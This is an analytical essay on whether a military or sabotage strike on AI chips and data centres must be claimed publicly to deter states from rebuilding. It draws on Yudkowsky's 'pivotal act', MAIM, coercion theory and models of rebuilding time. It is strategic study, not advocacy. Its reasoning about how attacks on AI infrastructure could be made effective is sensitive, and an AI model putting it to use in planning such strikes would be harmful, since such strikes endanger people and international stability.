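# Must a strike on AI hardware be claimed to stop states rebuilding it?

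## What would it mean to coerce states into not rebuilding AI hardware?

In the study of war and diplomacy, coercion means getting the other side to choose what you want by making it fear a harm it can still avoid. The theory developed mainly around nuclear weapons and bombing campaigns. Advanced AI runs on a large but finite stock of specialised hardware, and some writers have asked what would follow if someone destroyed much of it. The designs, the engineers and the money would mostly survive, so states and companies could build the hardware again. An attacker who wanted it to stay gone would need them to decide against rebuilding, and fear of a second strike is one thing that might persuade them. It is much less clear whether the attacker would have to claim the first strike to create that fear. Nobody has attacked AI hardware on anything like this scale, so the answer has to come from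 theory and from the history of other attacks.

### The hardware, and why anyone would destroy it

AI compute here means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run advanced AI, and the factories that make the chips. The factories matter because they set the pace at which anyone could replace the chips. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or rival designs such as Google's TPUs. The research group Epoch AI uses "AI compute" for the chips alone, weighted by their computing power. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) and estimates that the world's stock tripled during that year. The chips in an earlier Epoch AI count, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the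 average consumption of New York City.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US firms own over 70 percent of the world's AI hardware and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. The figures don't show where the hardware is, but they give some indication of whom a striker would have to coerce. The losses would fall mainly on American firms, and the governments deciding whether to rebuild would include the most powerful ones in the world.

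Making the chips is harder than buying them. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out, takes specialised know-how that outsiders struggle to copy. Few companies succeed at any step of production. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators and that three firms share the market for the fast memory that sits beside them. This is also why people who want to govern AI by peaceful means focus on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips as the main physical form that AI development takes and says governments can restrict access to them. Algorithms, by contrast, spread by publication and copying and can't be physically destroyed.

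The best-known image of destroying AI hardware comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, five others will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches or exceeds people across the board.) A careful leader therefore gains very little by merely refraining from destroying the world. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to perform a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to end the period in which someone could build an uncontrollable AI. His usual example is "burn all GPUs".

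Yudkowsky does not propose destroying the world's GPUs. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act would need, and says he picked it partly so that he could tell anyone it outraged that he doesn't advocate it. An earlier version appears in a 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, in which self-replicating nanomachines melt every GPU and touch nothing else. Yudkowsky explains there that he has a different act in mind, which would be easier to make an AI carry out safely, and that he uses the GPUs to convey the scale. He was serious, however, when he later called in *Time* magazine for shutting down all the large GPU clusters, a demand that Futurism reported.

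The example works well enough as a yardstick, but as a description of events it leaves out what happens afterward, unless we read it as a lasting process that keeps destroying new chips as they appear. If people can replace the destroyed chips, the act only causes a delay, and a pivotal act has to do more than that.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to the idea of looking for such an act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepts that humanity should change course but rejects getting the whole change from one act by one institution or one AI system. He argues that being an institution willing to carry out a pivotal act has side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. He is concerned with the time before the act, but anyone known to have carried it out would still have enemies afterward.

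By 2026 the idea of attacking AI hardware had moved from thought experiments into policy papers, where the smaller aim was to hold back one rival. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, rival states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then published a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes on what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes discussed sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and put missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option.

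### Brute force and coercion

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from coercion, which gives us terms for thinking about the aftermath of a strike. With brute force, a country takes, holds or destroys something regardless of what the other side decides, and only opposing strength can stop it. With coercion, it uses its power to hurt so that the other side chooses to give way. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, since the victim yields because it expects more violence, not because of the damage already done.

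Schelling says violence can coerce only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving the coercer what he wants. A prisoner who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to cooperate. Coercion also fails when the two sides' interests are wholly opposed, because the victim must prefer giving in to suffering the pain.

Burning a data centre is brute force, because it works whatever the owner wants. Keeping the site empty for twenty years depends on what a great many people choose to do in that time. Ohnishi (2019), in *Compellence and Coercive Diplomacy*, makes this distinction for weapons of mass destruction. He writes that an attacker can eliminate the weapons a state already has, but only the state can decide to give up the programme. The same distinction, applied to chips, is the core of the argument about AI hardware.

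The attacker could instead destroy each new data centre as it went up, which would again be brute force and need nobody's consent. But builders who had watched this happen twice would start to ask whether a third attempt was worth the money, and the attacker would then be coercing them, whether or not he intended to. Ohnishi accepts that the line blurs here and treats the difference as one of degree. Schelling thought the distinction lay as often in the intent as in the instrument. Soldiers who killed Comanches to be rid of them were using brute force, while soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the rest behave were using coercion. A first strike on AI compute could do both, by destroying the chips and showing their owners what would happen to any replacements.

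Coercion comes in several kinds. Ohnishi explains two of them with the example of a parent, a child and a video game, and the same example can illustrate the others.

- Deterrence is coercion meant to keep someone from starting an action. The parent warns the child not to switch the game on before the homework is done.
- Compellence, a word that Schelling coined, is coercion meant to make someone act, stop or give something up. The child is already playing, and the parent demands that the game go off.
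- Punishment is a threat to cause pain. The parent will cut the child's allowance; the child can go on playing, but at a price.
- Denial is a threat to make the forbidden aim unattainable. The parent will take the game away.
- Assurance is the promise, implied in every coercive threat, that compliance will bring restraint. A child who expects to lose the allowance anyway may as well keep playing.

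A parent who walks in and locks the game in a cupboard without a word has used brute force. And all the threats depend on credibility, the child's belief that the parent can and will carry them out. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military readers, ties credibility to the source of a threat: it has to come from someone known to be both willing and able to do harm. (Other authors use these words differently. Ohnishi notes that the political scientist Robert Pape, for one, says "coercion" where Schelling would say "compellence".)

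Coercion by denial would mean that a government considering new data centres expects them to be destroyed before they earn back any of their cost. Coercion by punishment would mean that it expects to lose something else it values if it builds them. In either case, the government must also believe that it will be safe if it doesn't build.

### Four degrees of openness

An attacker can be more or less open about what he has done. Take a fire that destroys a data centre.

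An attack is secret if the victim doesn't know it happened, as when the owner of the hardware blames a fire on faulty wiring. Such an attack can destroy hardware but can hardly coerce anybody, since a victim who sees only bad luck will install better wiring and rebuild.

A strike is unclaimed if the owner can tell that somebody attacked, but the attacker stays silent or disavows it. The attacker may still be publicly known, because attribution, the judgement of the victim or a third party about who carried out an attack, can succeed without the attacker's help. A hidden striker is an attacker whose identity the victims do not know.

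A private claim is an admission made only to the government that was attacked. That government learns who attacked it, but its public and its allies may not. A claimed strike is one that the attacker publicly says it carried out.

None of the four amounts to a threat. An attacker could say "we did this," which is about the past, without adding "we will do it again if you rebuild." An attacker could also, at least in principle, make that threat anonymously. Discussions of the subject go wrong most easily by assuming that no one knows who carried out an unclaimed attack, or that a claim of responsibility already contains a demand.

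### The argument in premises

With these terms the case for claiming the strike takes a few lines.

1. After a strike, states can rebuild the AI hardware.
2. They will rebuild it unless they fear another strike.
3. To have that fear, they need to know what the striker demands and to believe in an author who can and will strike again.
4. An open claim, joined to a stated threat, supplies both the demand and the author.
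5. The claim also tells the victims whom to hit back, and so invites retaliation.

The usual conclusion is that a striker who wants the hardware to stay gone must claim the strike and accept the retaliation. The premises show only that a claim would be enough. Showing that a claim is necessary requires the further assumption that nothing else would work, whether a private message, an unsigned warning, or a pattern of attacks that makes the threat clear without a claim. The fifth premise isn't needed to derive the conclusion, but it makes acting on the conclusion harmful to the striker, who therefore has a reason to look for an alternative.

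It is hard to deny that states could rebuild, since the world tripled its stock of AI chips in a single year. But the factories were running then, and it is unclear how long rebuilding would take without them. The longer it would take, the less a threat would have to accomplish.

The claim that only fear would stop them is more doubtful, because governments might agree to hold back. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop ways to tell from the hardware whether someone is training a new model or only running a finished one, and back this up with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something harmless, they can be confident that nobody is running a dangerous project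 in secret. Both schemes need governments to cooperate, and strikes on data centres would make that harder. Fear might also not be enough to stop a state from rebuilding. A state convinced that AI will settle the balance of power might be very afraid of a second strike and still rebuild, because it would lose more by giving way than by being struck again.

Schelling can be cited on both sides of the question of whether the fear needs a stated demand and a known author. He writes that the victim has to know what the coercer wants. Yet he also recalls that the Americans took Mexico City in 1847 and traded it for everything they wanted from the war, without having to say what they could do to the city, because the bombardment of Veracruz had already made that plain. A threat can therefore go unspoken, but the Mexican government knew whose army it was facing, and the victim of a hidden striker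 would not. Biddle's phrase about a source "known to be willing and able" is open to dispute here, because it could mean that the victim must know who the source is or only what it has done.

Critics can also doubt that claiming a strike would have the effect described in the fourth premise. Victims may not believe the claim. Even if they do, knowing who struck once does not prove that the attacker could strike again, and they may not trust his promise to stop if they comply.

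The reaction to Stokes's report gives a small hint of how a state might respond to an actual strike. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and reminded readers that both countries have nuclear weapons. Angry commentary is easy to publish, and it doesn't show what Beijing would do after an attack or how much of the risk of retaliation would come from claiming responsibility. If the victims would have identified the attacker anyway, a claim adds publicity and humiliation, but if they would never have found out, the claim creates the entire risk.

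## How long would the hardware stay gone if nobody feared a second strike?

If the hardware took decades to replace, an attacker could destroy it and stay silent, without needing anyone to fear a second strike. So it matters how fast states and companies would rebuild it if they treated the strike as a one-off disaster, like an earthquake.

### When the factories keep running

As a first estimate, suppose the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt). (If it triples every year, g = ln 3, or about 1.1.) A strike at time zero destroys a share f of the stock but spares the factories, which ship as many chips as they would have without it. The shortfall therefore stays fixed at f while the stock keeps growing, and after t years the world has e^(gt) − f.

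To turn the shortfall into a delay, we ask how much earlier an undamaged world would have had the same amount. The answer is

delay = −(1/g) · ln(1 − f·e^(−gt)).

If the stock of chips triples every year and a strike destroys 90 percent of it, the delay on the day of the strike is 2.1 years, the time the stock takes to grow tenfold. The world regains its old stock after seven months, and a year after the strike the delay is down to about four months.

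Growth was threefold in 2025 and seems to have slowed a little since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The 2.5-fold figure covers new chips, not the whole stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the stock will grow somewhat more slowly, at 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

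The formula gives these delays for the three growth rates when the strike destroys 90 percent of the chips:

| Yearly growth | Delay on the day | One year later | Two years later | Old stock regained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 2.8 years | 7.6 months | 2.9 months | 9.5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.8 months | 2.0 months | 8.4 months |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.9 months | 1.2 months | 7.0 months |

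A more thorough strike makes surprisingly little difference after a year. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, destroying 99 percent of it instead of 90 doubles the initial delay to five years, but adds less than a month to the delay that remains a year later. Even if every AI chip in the world were destroyed, the delay a year later would be under seven months, because nearly all of the stock is recent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. In the third quarter of 2026 a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

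New chips also need data centres to run in. Installing the chips is quick. Epoch AI reports that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware in the spring of 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Constructing the building takes longer. The fastest build was probably xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which xAI says took 122 days, but the company started with an empty factory building. A large site built from nothing usually takes a year or more, often because of the wait for electricity. If a strike left the world with plenty of chips and too few buildings, the delays in the table would grow by some months, perhaps by a year, but would still be short.

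These delays are short only because AI hardware is booming. If the stock grew just 1.5-fold a year, the same strike would set it back 5.7 years on the day. A year later it would still be more than two years behind, and the world would need 19 months to regain what it had lost. Such a slowdown is quite possible. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. So the premise that destruction wears off quickly becomes weaker if the industry matures.

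### When the factories stop

Suppose production also stops for L years, then resumes at its old level and grows as before. The world falls another year behind for each year the factories are out of action. When they restart, the delay is L plus the 2.5 years from the burned chips. The 2.5 years then fade as they did above, but the L years remain. With a three-year stop, the delay is 5.5 years at the restart and 3.5 years a year later, and it then settles towards three.

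The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how long it takes to build a chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in the spring of 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took a little over two and a half years. Intel announced two Ohio factories in 2022 and planned to open them in 2025, but it has since delayed the first until 2030 or 2031, chiefly to spread the cost and wait for demand. These cases suggest that a company can build a factory in about three years if it badly wants one, but can take a decade if it has doubts.

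Nobody has had to rebuild the leading factories all at once, and it isn't obvious whether that would be faster or slower than building them in peacetime. Governments could waive permits and pay for night shifts. But every builder would be ordering the same scarce machines at the same time, and there would be fewer running factories to supply experienced staff, as they do for new factories in peacetime.

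The assumption that production resumes at its old level may be too gloomy in any case, since engineers can go on designing chips while the factories are down. AI 2027 splits its forecast of compute growth into better chips, at 1.35-fold a year, and more chips, at 1.65-fold. If the designs kept improving at that pace through a three-year stop, the first chips off the rebuilt lines would each do about two and a half times as much as the last ones before the strike. That would take roughly a year off the lasting delay. (This is probably too generous, because part of the improvement comes from better factories.)

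### Fewer chips, better algorithms

The delay discussed so far is the time needed to replace the hardware. But a striker worried about dangerous AI cares about what people can do with that hardware, which also depends on algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and those methods would survive a strike. The usual measure that accounts for this is "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it.

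If efficiency grows at rate a, the 1/g at the front of the formula becomes 1/(g + a). Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms double the value of every chip each year. With the hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute then grows fivefold. This shortens the delay from losing 90 percent of the chips from 2.5 years to 1.4 years, measured on the day of the strike, and from six months to a little over three months, measured a year later. The lasting delay from a three-year stop in production also shrinks, to 1.7 years, because the algorithms keep improving while the factories are down.

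The shorter figures agree with a rule of thumb from a different debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the value of a tenfold advantage in compute at about one to two years. Losing 90 percent of one's chips is a tenfold disadvantage, so we would expect the 1.4-year figure, and the 2.5-year figure from counting chips alone looks too long.

But researchers test their ideas on chips. With a tenth of the hardware, they would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements, so the true delay would lie somewhere between the two sets of figures. How heavily algorithmic progress depends on compute is one of the main unsettled questions here. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of MAIM, points to advances that don't depend on large clusters in particular places. It concludes that sabotage might delay the most advanced systems for a while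 but could not plausibly halt progress permanently.

### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how long a strike would delay a state from training a given kind of advanced AI, up to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It sets the amount of effective compute that the training would need, projects the chips that the United States and China will have, and lets algorithms improve at a speed that depends on how much compute researchers have. The delay is the extra time that the state needs to reach the required amount when a strike is added to the projection. The runs differ in how much compute the strike destroys, whether chip production also stops, whether the strikes continue, and whether the victim gathers its remaining chips into one project.

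The estimated delay across these cases is very roughly one to five years. Destroying between half and 90 percent of the existing compute has very little effect alone, because so many new chips arrive each year that they soon make up for the loss. Stopping production delays progress nearly ten times as much at its peak, but the effect fades as the target comes closer, since by then the state has already installed most of the chips it needs. Governments are unlikely to contemplate anything so drastic before they have seen very powerful AI, and by then a strike would delay progress less. Destroying chips and stopping production together doesn't raise the peak much, but the effect lasts longer.

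Continued destruction works much better. The strikes destroy 90 percent of the compute at the start and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month. Because compute has diminishing returns, each further loss hurts research more as the total approaches zero. The simulation leaves out the burden each further round would place on the striker. Even so, no simulated strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, whether or not the destruction continued.

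Two of the assumptions shorten these delays. One is that AI increasingly takes over AI research, so that algorithms improve explosively near the end and a shortage of chips matters less. If that doesn't happen, the three-year ceiling has little support. The other is that the victim's government keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to keep to the original building schedule. The compute projection, however, may make the delays slightly too long. It comes from Romeo Dean, who also wrote the AI 2027 forecast, and if it uses the same 2.25-fold growth, it is a little slower than what Epoch AI has measured. This is one researcher's model, built on several layers of forecasts, so it is better evidence for the order of magnitude than for any particular number. The simple formula gives the same order of magnitude, but the two aren't fully independent, because both assume that chip production keeps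 growing fast.

If the government gives the leading AI company nine tenths of the surviving chips and of all later ones, to use only for research, this pooling nearly cancels the effect of a strike on both chips and production. After a lighter strike, the company can even end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

A country could lose nine tenths of its AI chips while its leading project lost only about half its compute, because even the largest developers use a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest is used to run other companies' models, recommend videos, choose advertisements and so on. Epoch AI also estimates that about 72 percent of the AI compute that has come into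 use since 2022 is in the United States. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of that US compute and the government gave nine tenths of the remainder to one project, the project would have about 6.5 percent of the old world total, or around half of what OpenAI had before. At current growth rates, losing half equals losing about nine months of growth.

The surviving chips would be of different kinds and scattered over many sites, so a pooled tenth would be less useful than one large cluster, particularly for training a single big model. Pooling also works only once. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry as a whole, so in a few years there may be much less idle or unimportant compute to take over.

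The simulation's author also doubts that the delay would be worth having. A state that has just lost its data centres is likely to move AI development into hardened sites under military control and to put weapons first. A strike meant to gain time for making AI safe would gain that time, but the research would then be run by people who had a more urgent concern than safety.

### Who would pay for rebuilding

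All these estimates assume that somebody will finance the new hardware, but the simulation's author concedes that private investors and their insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that someone may blow up. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf are a first real test of that reluctance.

The industry has less spare cash than its size suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies that spend this much depend on lenders and shareholders to keep building, and those investors could refuse. If they did, growth would drop, and the slow case of 1.5-fold growth or less would be the better guide. The hardware might then stay gone for years without anyone having issued a threat, but the investors would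 still be acting out of fear of another strike, which this section assumes nobody has.

Governments could pay for the rebuilding. A trillion dollars a year is about what the United States spends on its armed forces, so a country that rich could afford it if it thought its security was at stake, but nearly all others could not. A government that only wanted advanced AI would pay less, because it could leave advertising and video recommendations to recover without public money. An attack would also be a strong argument for paying, since a defence ministry will find it hard to say that the country can do without machines that a rival, or some other attacker, thought dangerous enough to destroy. The officials who funded the rebuilding would then know that the site might be hit again, and would have decided to build there anyway or to build underground.

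## Is "do not rebuild" a deterrent threat or a compellent one?

A state that has carried out the strike might warn other governments that it will strike again if they rebuild. Whether they obey may depend on what kind of threat this is, since strategists generally expect deterrence to work more often than compellence. The demand "do not rebuild" has features of both.

### A ban on a future act, or an order to accept a loss

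"Do not rebuild" can be called a deterrent threat because the striker forbids something that hasn't happened yet, and the other states can obey by doing nothing. Ohnishi sorts uses of force by whether they change the status quo or preserve it. On that scheme the strike is offence, but the threat that follows is deterrence, because the striker now wants to preserve the status quo.

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, a catalogue of threats between states, draws the line in much the same place. He counts a threat as compellent only if the challenger demands a material change to the status quo. If a state has already seized what it wants and warns the owner off, he counts that as deterrence. For example, he leaves out the 1996 episode in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the island of Imia and telling each other to drop their claims. He also leaves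 out threats meant to stop a state from going back to how things recently were, which is almost exactly what a threat against rebuilding does, though he grants that such threats might look compellent to the target.

The case for calling "do not rebuild" a compellent threat is that the target must accept a loss to comply. In 1903 the United States threatened to protect Panama, which was breaking away from Colombia. Colombia had only to hold back its army, but that meant giving up a province. Sechser recounts that the political scientists Lebow and Stein, in criticising earlier research, therefore classed the threat as compellence. A state told not to rebuild is in Colombia's position, since doing nothing means accepting that its data centres are gone for good. Sechser also mentions that people's aversion to losses may make them resist compellence more, which would help explain why it is hard.

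Complying would also require action, because on the day of the strike there would be half-finished data centres, chips on order and electricity contracts that somebody would have to cancel. The government would then have to show the striker that it had cancelled them, because a striker that couldn't tell might attack anyway.

### Schelling's tests

In Schelling's account, deterrent and compellent threats differ in who has to move first, whether there is a deadline, and whether the target can pass off its compliance as its own choice.

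"Do not rebuild" is closer to a deterrent threat if the strike destroyed the chip factories, and closer to a compellent one if it destroyed only the chips. A deterrer sets a limit and waits, leaving the decision to start a fight to whoever crosses it. A compeller has to start something and often, as Biddle notes, keep up the punishment until the other side acts. With the factories gone, rebuilding would need a deliberate first step, and the striker could wait for someone to take it. If the factories survived, new chips would keep shipping, and at recent growth rates the world would have its old stock back within a year without anyone making a new decision, so the striker would have to make people stop.

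Schelling thought a compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target can put off complying forever. Sechser finds that explicit deadlines are rare, since leaders like to keep their options open. An order to halt work already under way needs a deadline, but a ban on new construction does not. Because the ban never expires, the striker would have to keep its threat believable for decades, through its own changes of government, for as long as anyone knew how to make chips.

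The test of appearances is the most awkward one for a striker that wants to claim the attack. A government that never acts can say that it never meant to, whereas one that abandons something under threat is plainly giving in. After a strike, few people would believe that a government had never meant to build, but it could save some face by saying that nobody would insure the sites, or that it had come to share the worries about AI. An open claim with a public threat would take away most of that cover, because everyone would know whose order the government was following. The announcement is supposed to make the threat work, but it also makes obeying more humiliating than it would be after a private warning.

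The demand is mostly deterrent by definition, but the governments that had to obey it would probably experience it as compellence, at least for the first few years, after which the empty sites might come to seem normal. Their experience matters more than the definition for predicting how they would react, so the record of compellent threats is the better guide.

### How often compellent threats work

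Sechser's dataset contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. He excludes threats against rebels and terrorists, and threats between states already at war. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 percent.

| Threats in Sechser's dataset | Successes | Success rate |
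|---|---|---|
| All | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spends more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spends less | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| With a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |

Other counts are lower. Biddle cites Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) puts the rate for American threats alone at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts. For comparison, Sechser cites two studies in which deterrent threats made on behalf of a third state succeeded 59 and 50 percent of the time. He treats the gap as only tentative evidence that compellence is harder, because states may use the two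 kinds of threat in different circumstances.

None of this fits AI hardware closely. More than half of Sechser's episodes involved territory. The target was a major power in only 36 of his 242 challenger-target pairs, while a ban on rebuilding would have to hold against the United States and China. He also counts partial compliance as failure, but an attacker might be content if rivals rebuilt only a tenth of what they had lost.

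The encouraging figures for shows of force may not apply to a strike on the world's data centres, even though a strike demonstrates more than moving troops to a border. Troops at a border threaten things the target still has. After a strike, the target has already lost the data centres it cared about, so the striker has to threaten to destroy a replacement that doesn't exist yet.

More generally, successful threats may never enter the record. Sechser tried to include threats that brought immediate compliance, which the standard datasets of disputes and crises tend to miss. But more than 90 percent of his cases are documented in contemporary news reports, so he has probably missed private threats that worked. Weak states may also give strong ones what they want before being threatened. The recorded threats by strong states would then be mainly against stubborn targets, and the 36 percent figure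 would understate how much strength helps a state get its way.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because leaders have little reason to make threats that they expect to fail. The recorded threats are mostly ones that somebody thought had a chance of working. Leaders usually avoid the sort of demand considered here, that every major power give up its AI hardware.

### Why strong states fail

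The strangest result in the table is that challengers with bigger military budgets did worse. Selection effects might explain it, but Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that reputation also matters. A target that gives in to a threat shows others that it can be coerced, so it may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept. The challenger can compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

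Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a border further from Leningrad. Finland refused, fought for more than three months and then ceded more than he had asked for, but the Soviet Union may have lost 127,000 soldiers in the war.

The casualty figure comes from Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, which also gives another reason why strong coercers fail. He models coercion as a single demand that the target can accept or refuse, and refusal leads to a costly war. A larger demand gains the coercer more if the target accepts, but it makes refusal more likely. A militarily powerful coercer is tempted to demand more and run the greater risk. In the model, coercers demand less when they believe the target is resolute, so they succeed more often.

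A ban on rebuilding is a very large demand, and a state able to enforce it could enforce other bans. Governments would have to wonder what that state would forbid next, perhaps robots or satellites. Sechser's remedy would be to demand less, for example by allowing older chips, or to pay for compliance.

### The promise inside the threat

Pauly doubts that payment would be enough, because a bribe doesn't address the target's suspicion that it will be punished anyway. He argues that the steps coercers take to look serious also undermine their assurances, and calls this the assurance dilemma. If a state had just destroyed most of the world's AI chips, others would believe its threat to strike again if they rebuilt, but would doubt its promise to leave them alone if they didn't.

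A coercer may punish a target that has complied because it was lying, but Pauly focuses on how an honest coercer can end up doing so. He draws on the history of four nuclear programmes. South Africa's leaders saw no point in conceding on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Coercers can also lose control of allies or legislatures that want more than they do. And a concession may reveal something that leads the coercer to raise its demands. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the Gulf War and let inspectors in, but it admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually concluded that sanctions would continue with or without inspectors, and stopped cooperating.

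A government that obeyed a demand not to rebuild could face any of these problems after a strike on its AI hardware. The striker might attack it over another dispute, or another state might decide to enforce the ban more strictly. If the government opened its records to prove that it wasn't rebuilding, the striker would learn where the remaining chips were.

In one respect, though, the threat might be easier to trust than most. The concluding chapter of Pauly's book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes the ideal threat as one that loses its force when the target complies. In 2016 Turkey's president threatened to send Syrian refugees on to Europe unless the European Union paid for their care. Once the refugees were housed in Turkey with that money, the threat was much weaker. A threat to destroy only new data centres is similar, because a country without data centres has no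 targets to strike, whereas a threat to punish it by hitting ports or power stations could still be carried out after it complied. This is an argument for coercion by denial, but the striker would still have its weapons after the target complied, and could use them on something else.

A striker that kept its own AI hardware would create a further problem, because it would be asking its rivals to stay weak while it grew strong. Pauly treats this kind of problem separately, as a commitment problem. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications, which left it less able to refuse the next demand. With AI, a rival's position could worsen very fast. If the striker's stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost sixteen times as large after three years, while an obedient rival's would not have grown. Even if the striker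 sincerely promised in the first year never to exploit its lead, the rival would have to trust whoever governed the striker in the third year, and by then the rival would have little means of resisting.

### Giving something up in return

The most direct remedy is for the striker to give up its own AI hardware. "Burn all GPUs", taken literally, would include the striker's. Pauly points out that a coercer who throws away the stick becomes easier to trust but harder to fear. AI hardware partly escapes this trade-off, because a striker could give up its data centres and keep its missiles. (It escapes less if the striker needs AI to carry out the attacks.)

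Destroying its own chips first would also make a state's threat seem less like extortion. Pauly's concluding chapter uses the political scientist Kenneth Oye's distinction between extorting, which is inventing a penalty to get one's way, and explaining, which is pointing out what it would already be in one's interest to do. A state that had destroyed its own chips could say more plausibly that it considers these machines too dangerous for anyone to own, and so would have reason to destroy new ones. The same statement would sound like extortion from a state that had the world's last large data centre.

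Rivals would still suspect a hidden reserve, and the striker would still have its engineers and designs. It would also know better than anyone that no second striker was waiting to punish it for rebuilding. So the sacrifice needs joint inspection of each other's sites, and the proposals for verifying AI agreements through chips would be the natural starting point. Inspection would let a state prove that it was obeying, and might keep the striker from bombing an ordinary server hall by mistake. It would also give each side a list of the other's sites, which is more useful to the side readier to strike. To reduce the target's fear of exposure, Pauly proposes that the coercer show the target what it already knows, so that the target gives less away by admitting it. This helps only if the coercer's intelligence is good.

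Limiting both sides to the same modest amount of AI compute would demand less of them than a total ban. The victim could rebuild up to the limit, and the striker would have to cut down to it. Sechser recommends making smaller demands, and a government could present its compliance as keeping a treaty, which is easier to defend at home than obeying an ultimatum. Korea offers a loose parallel. Pauly, in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, classes the demand that the North give up its nuclear weapons as compellence and argues that conventional arms control can reassure both sides and steady deterrence. But the side with better algorithms would get more out of the same chips, and the limit would preserve its lead. Some governments would also refuse on principle to negotiate a treaty with a state that had just bombed them.

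All three remedies work only if other governments can identify the striker. An anonymous state could destroy its own chips, but nobody could verify that it had done so or hold it to a limit.

### Libya

The standard warning about such promises is Libya. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear weapons programme. In Pauly's account, the invasion of Iraq that year, which people often credit with frightening him into the deal, made him readier to consider one but also fed his suspicion that the Americans and British would disarm him and then attack anyway, so he asked for assurances. Over many months the two governments kept likely spoilers out of the talks and showed him intelligence from inside the smuggling network that had supplied him, so that he knew a confession would tell them little new. He took the risk, and eight years later American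 and British air power helped to overthrow him.

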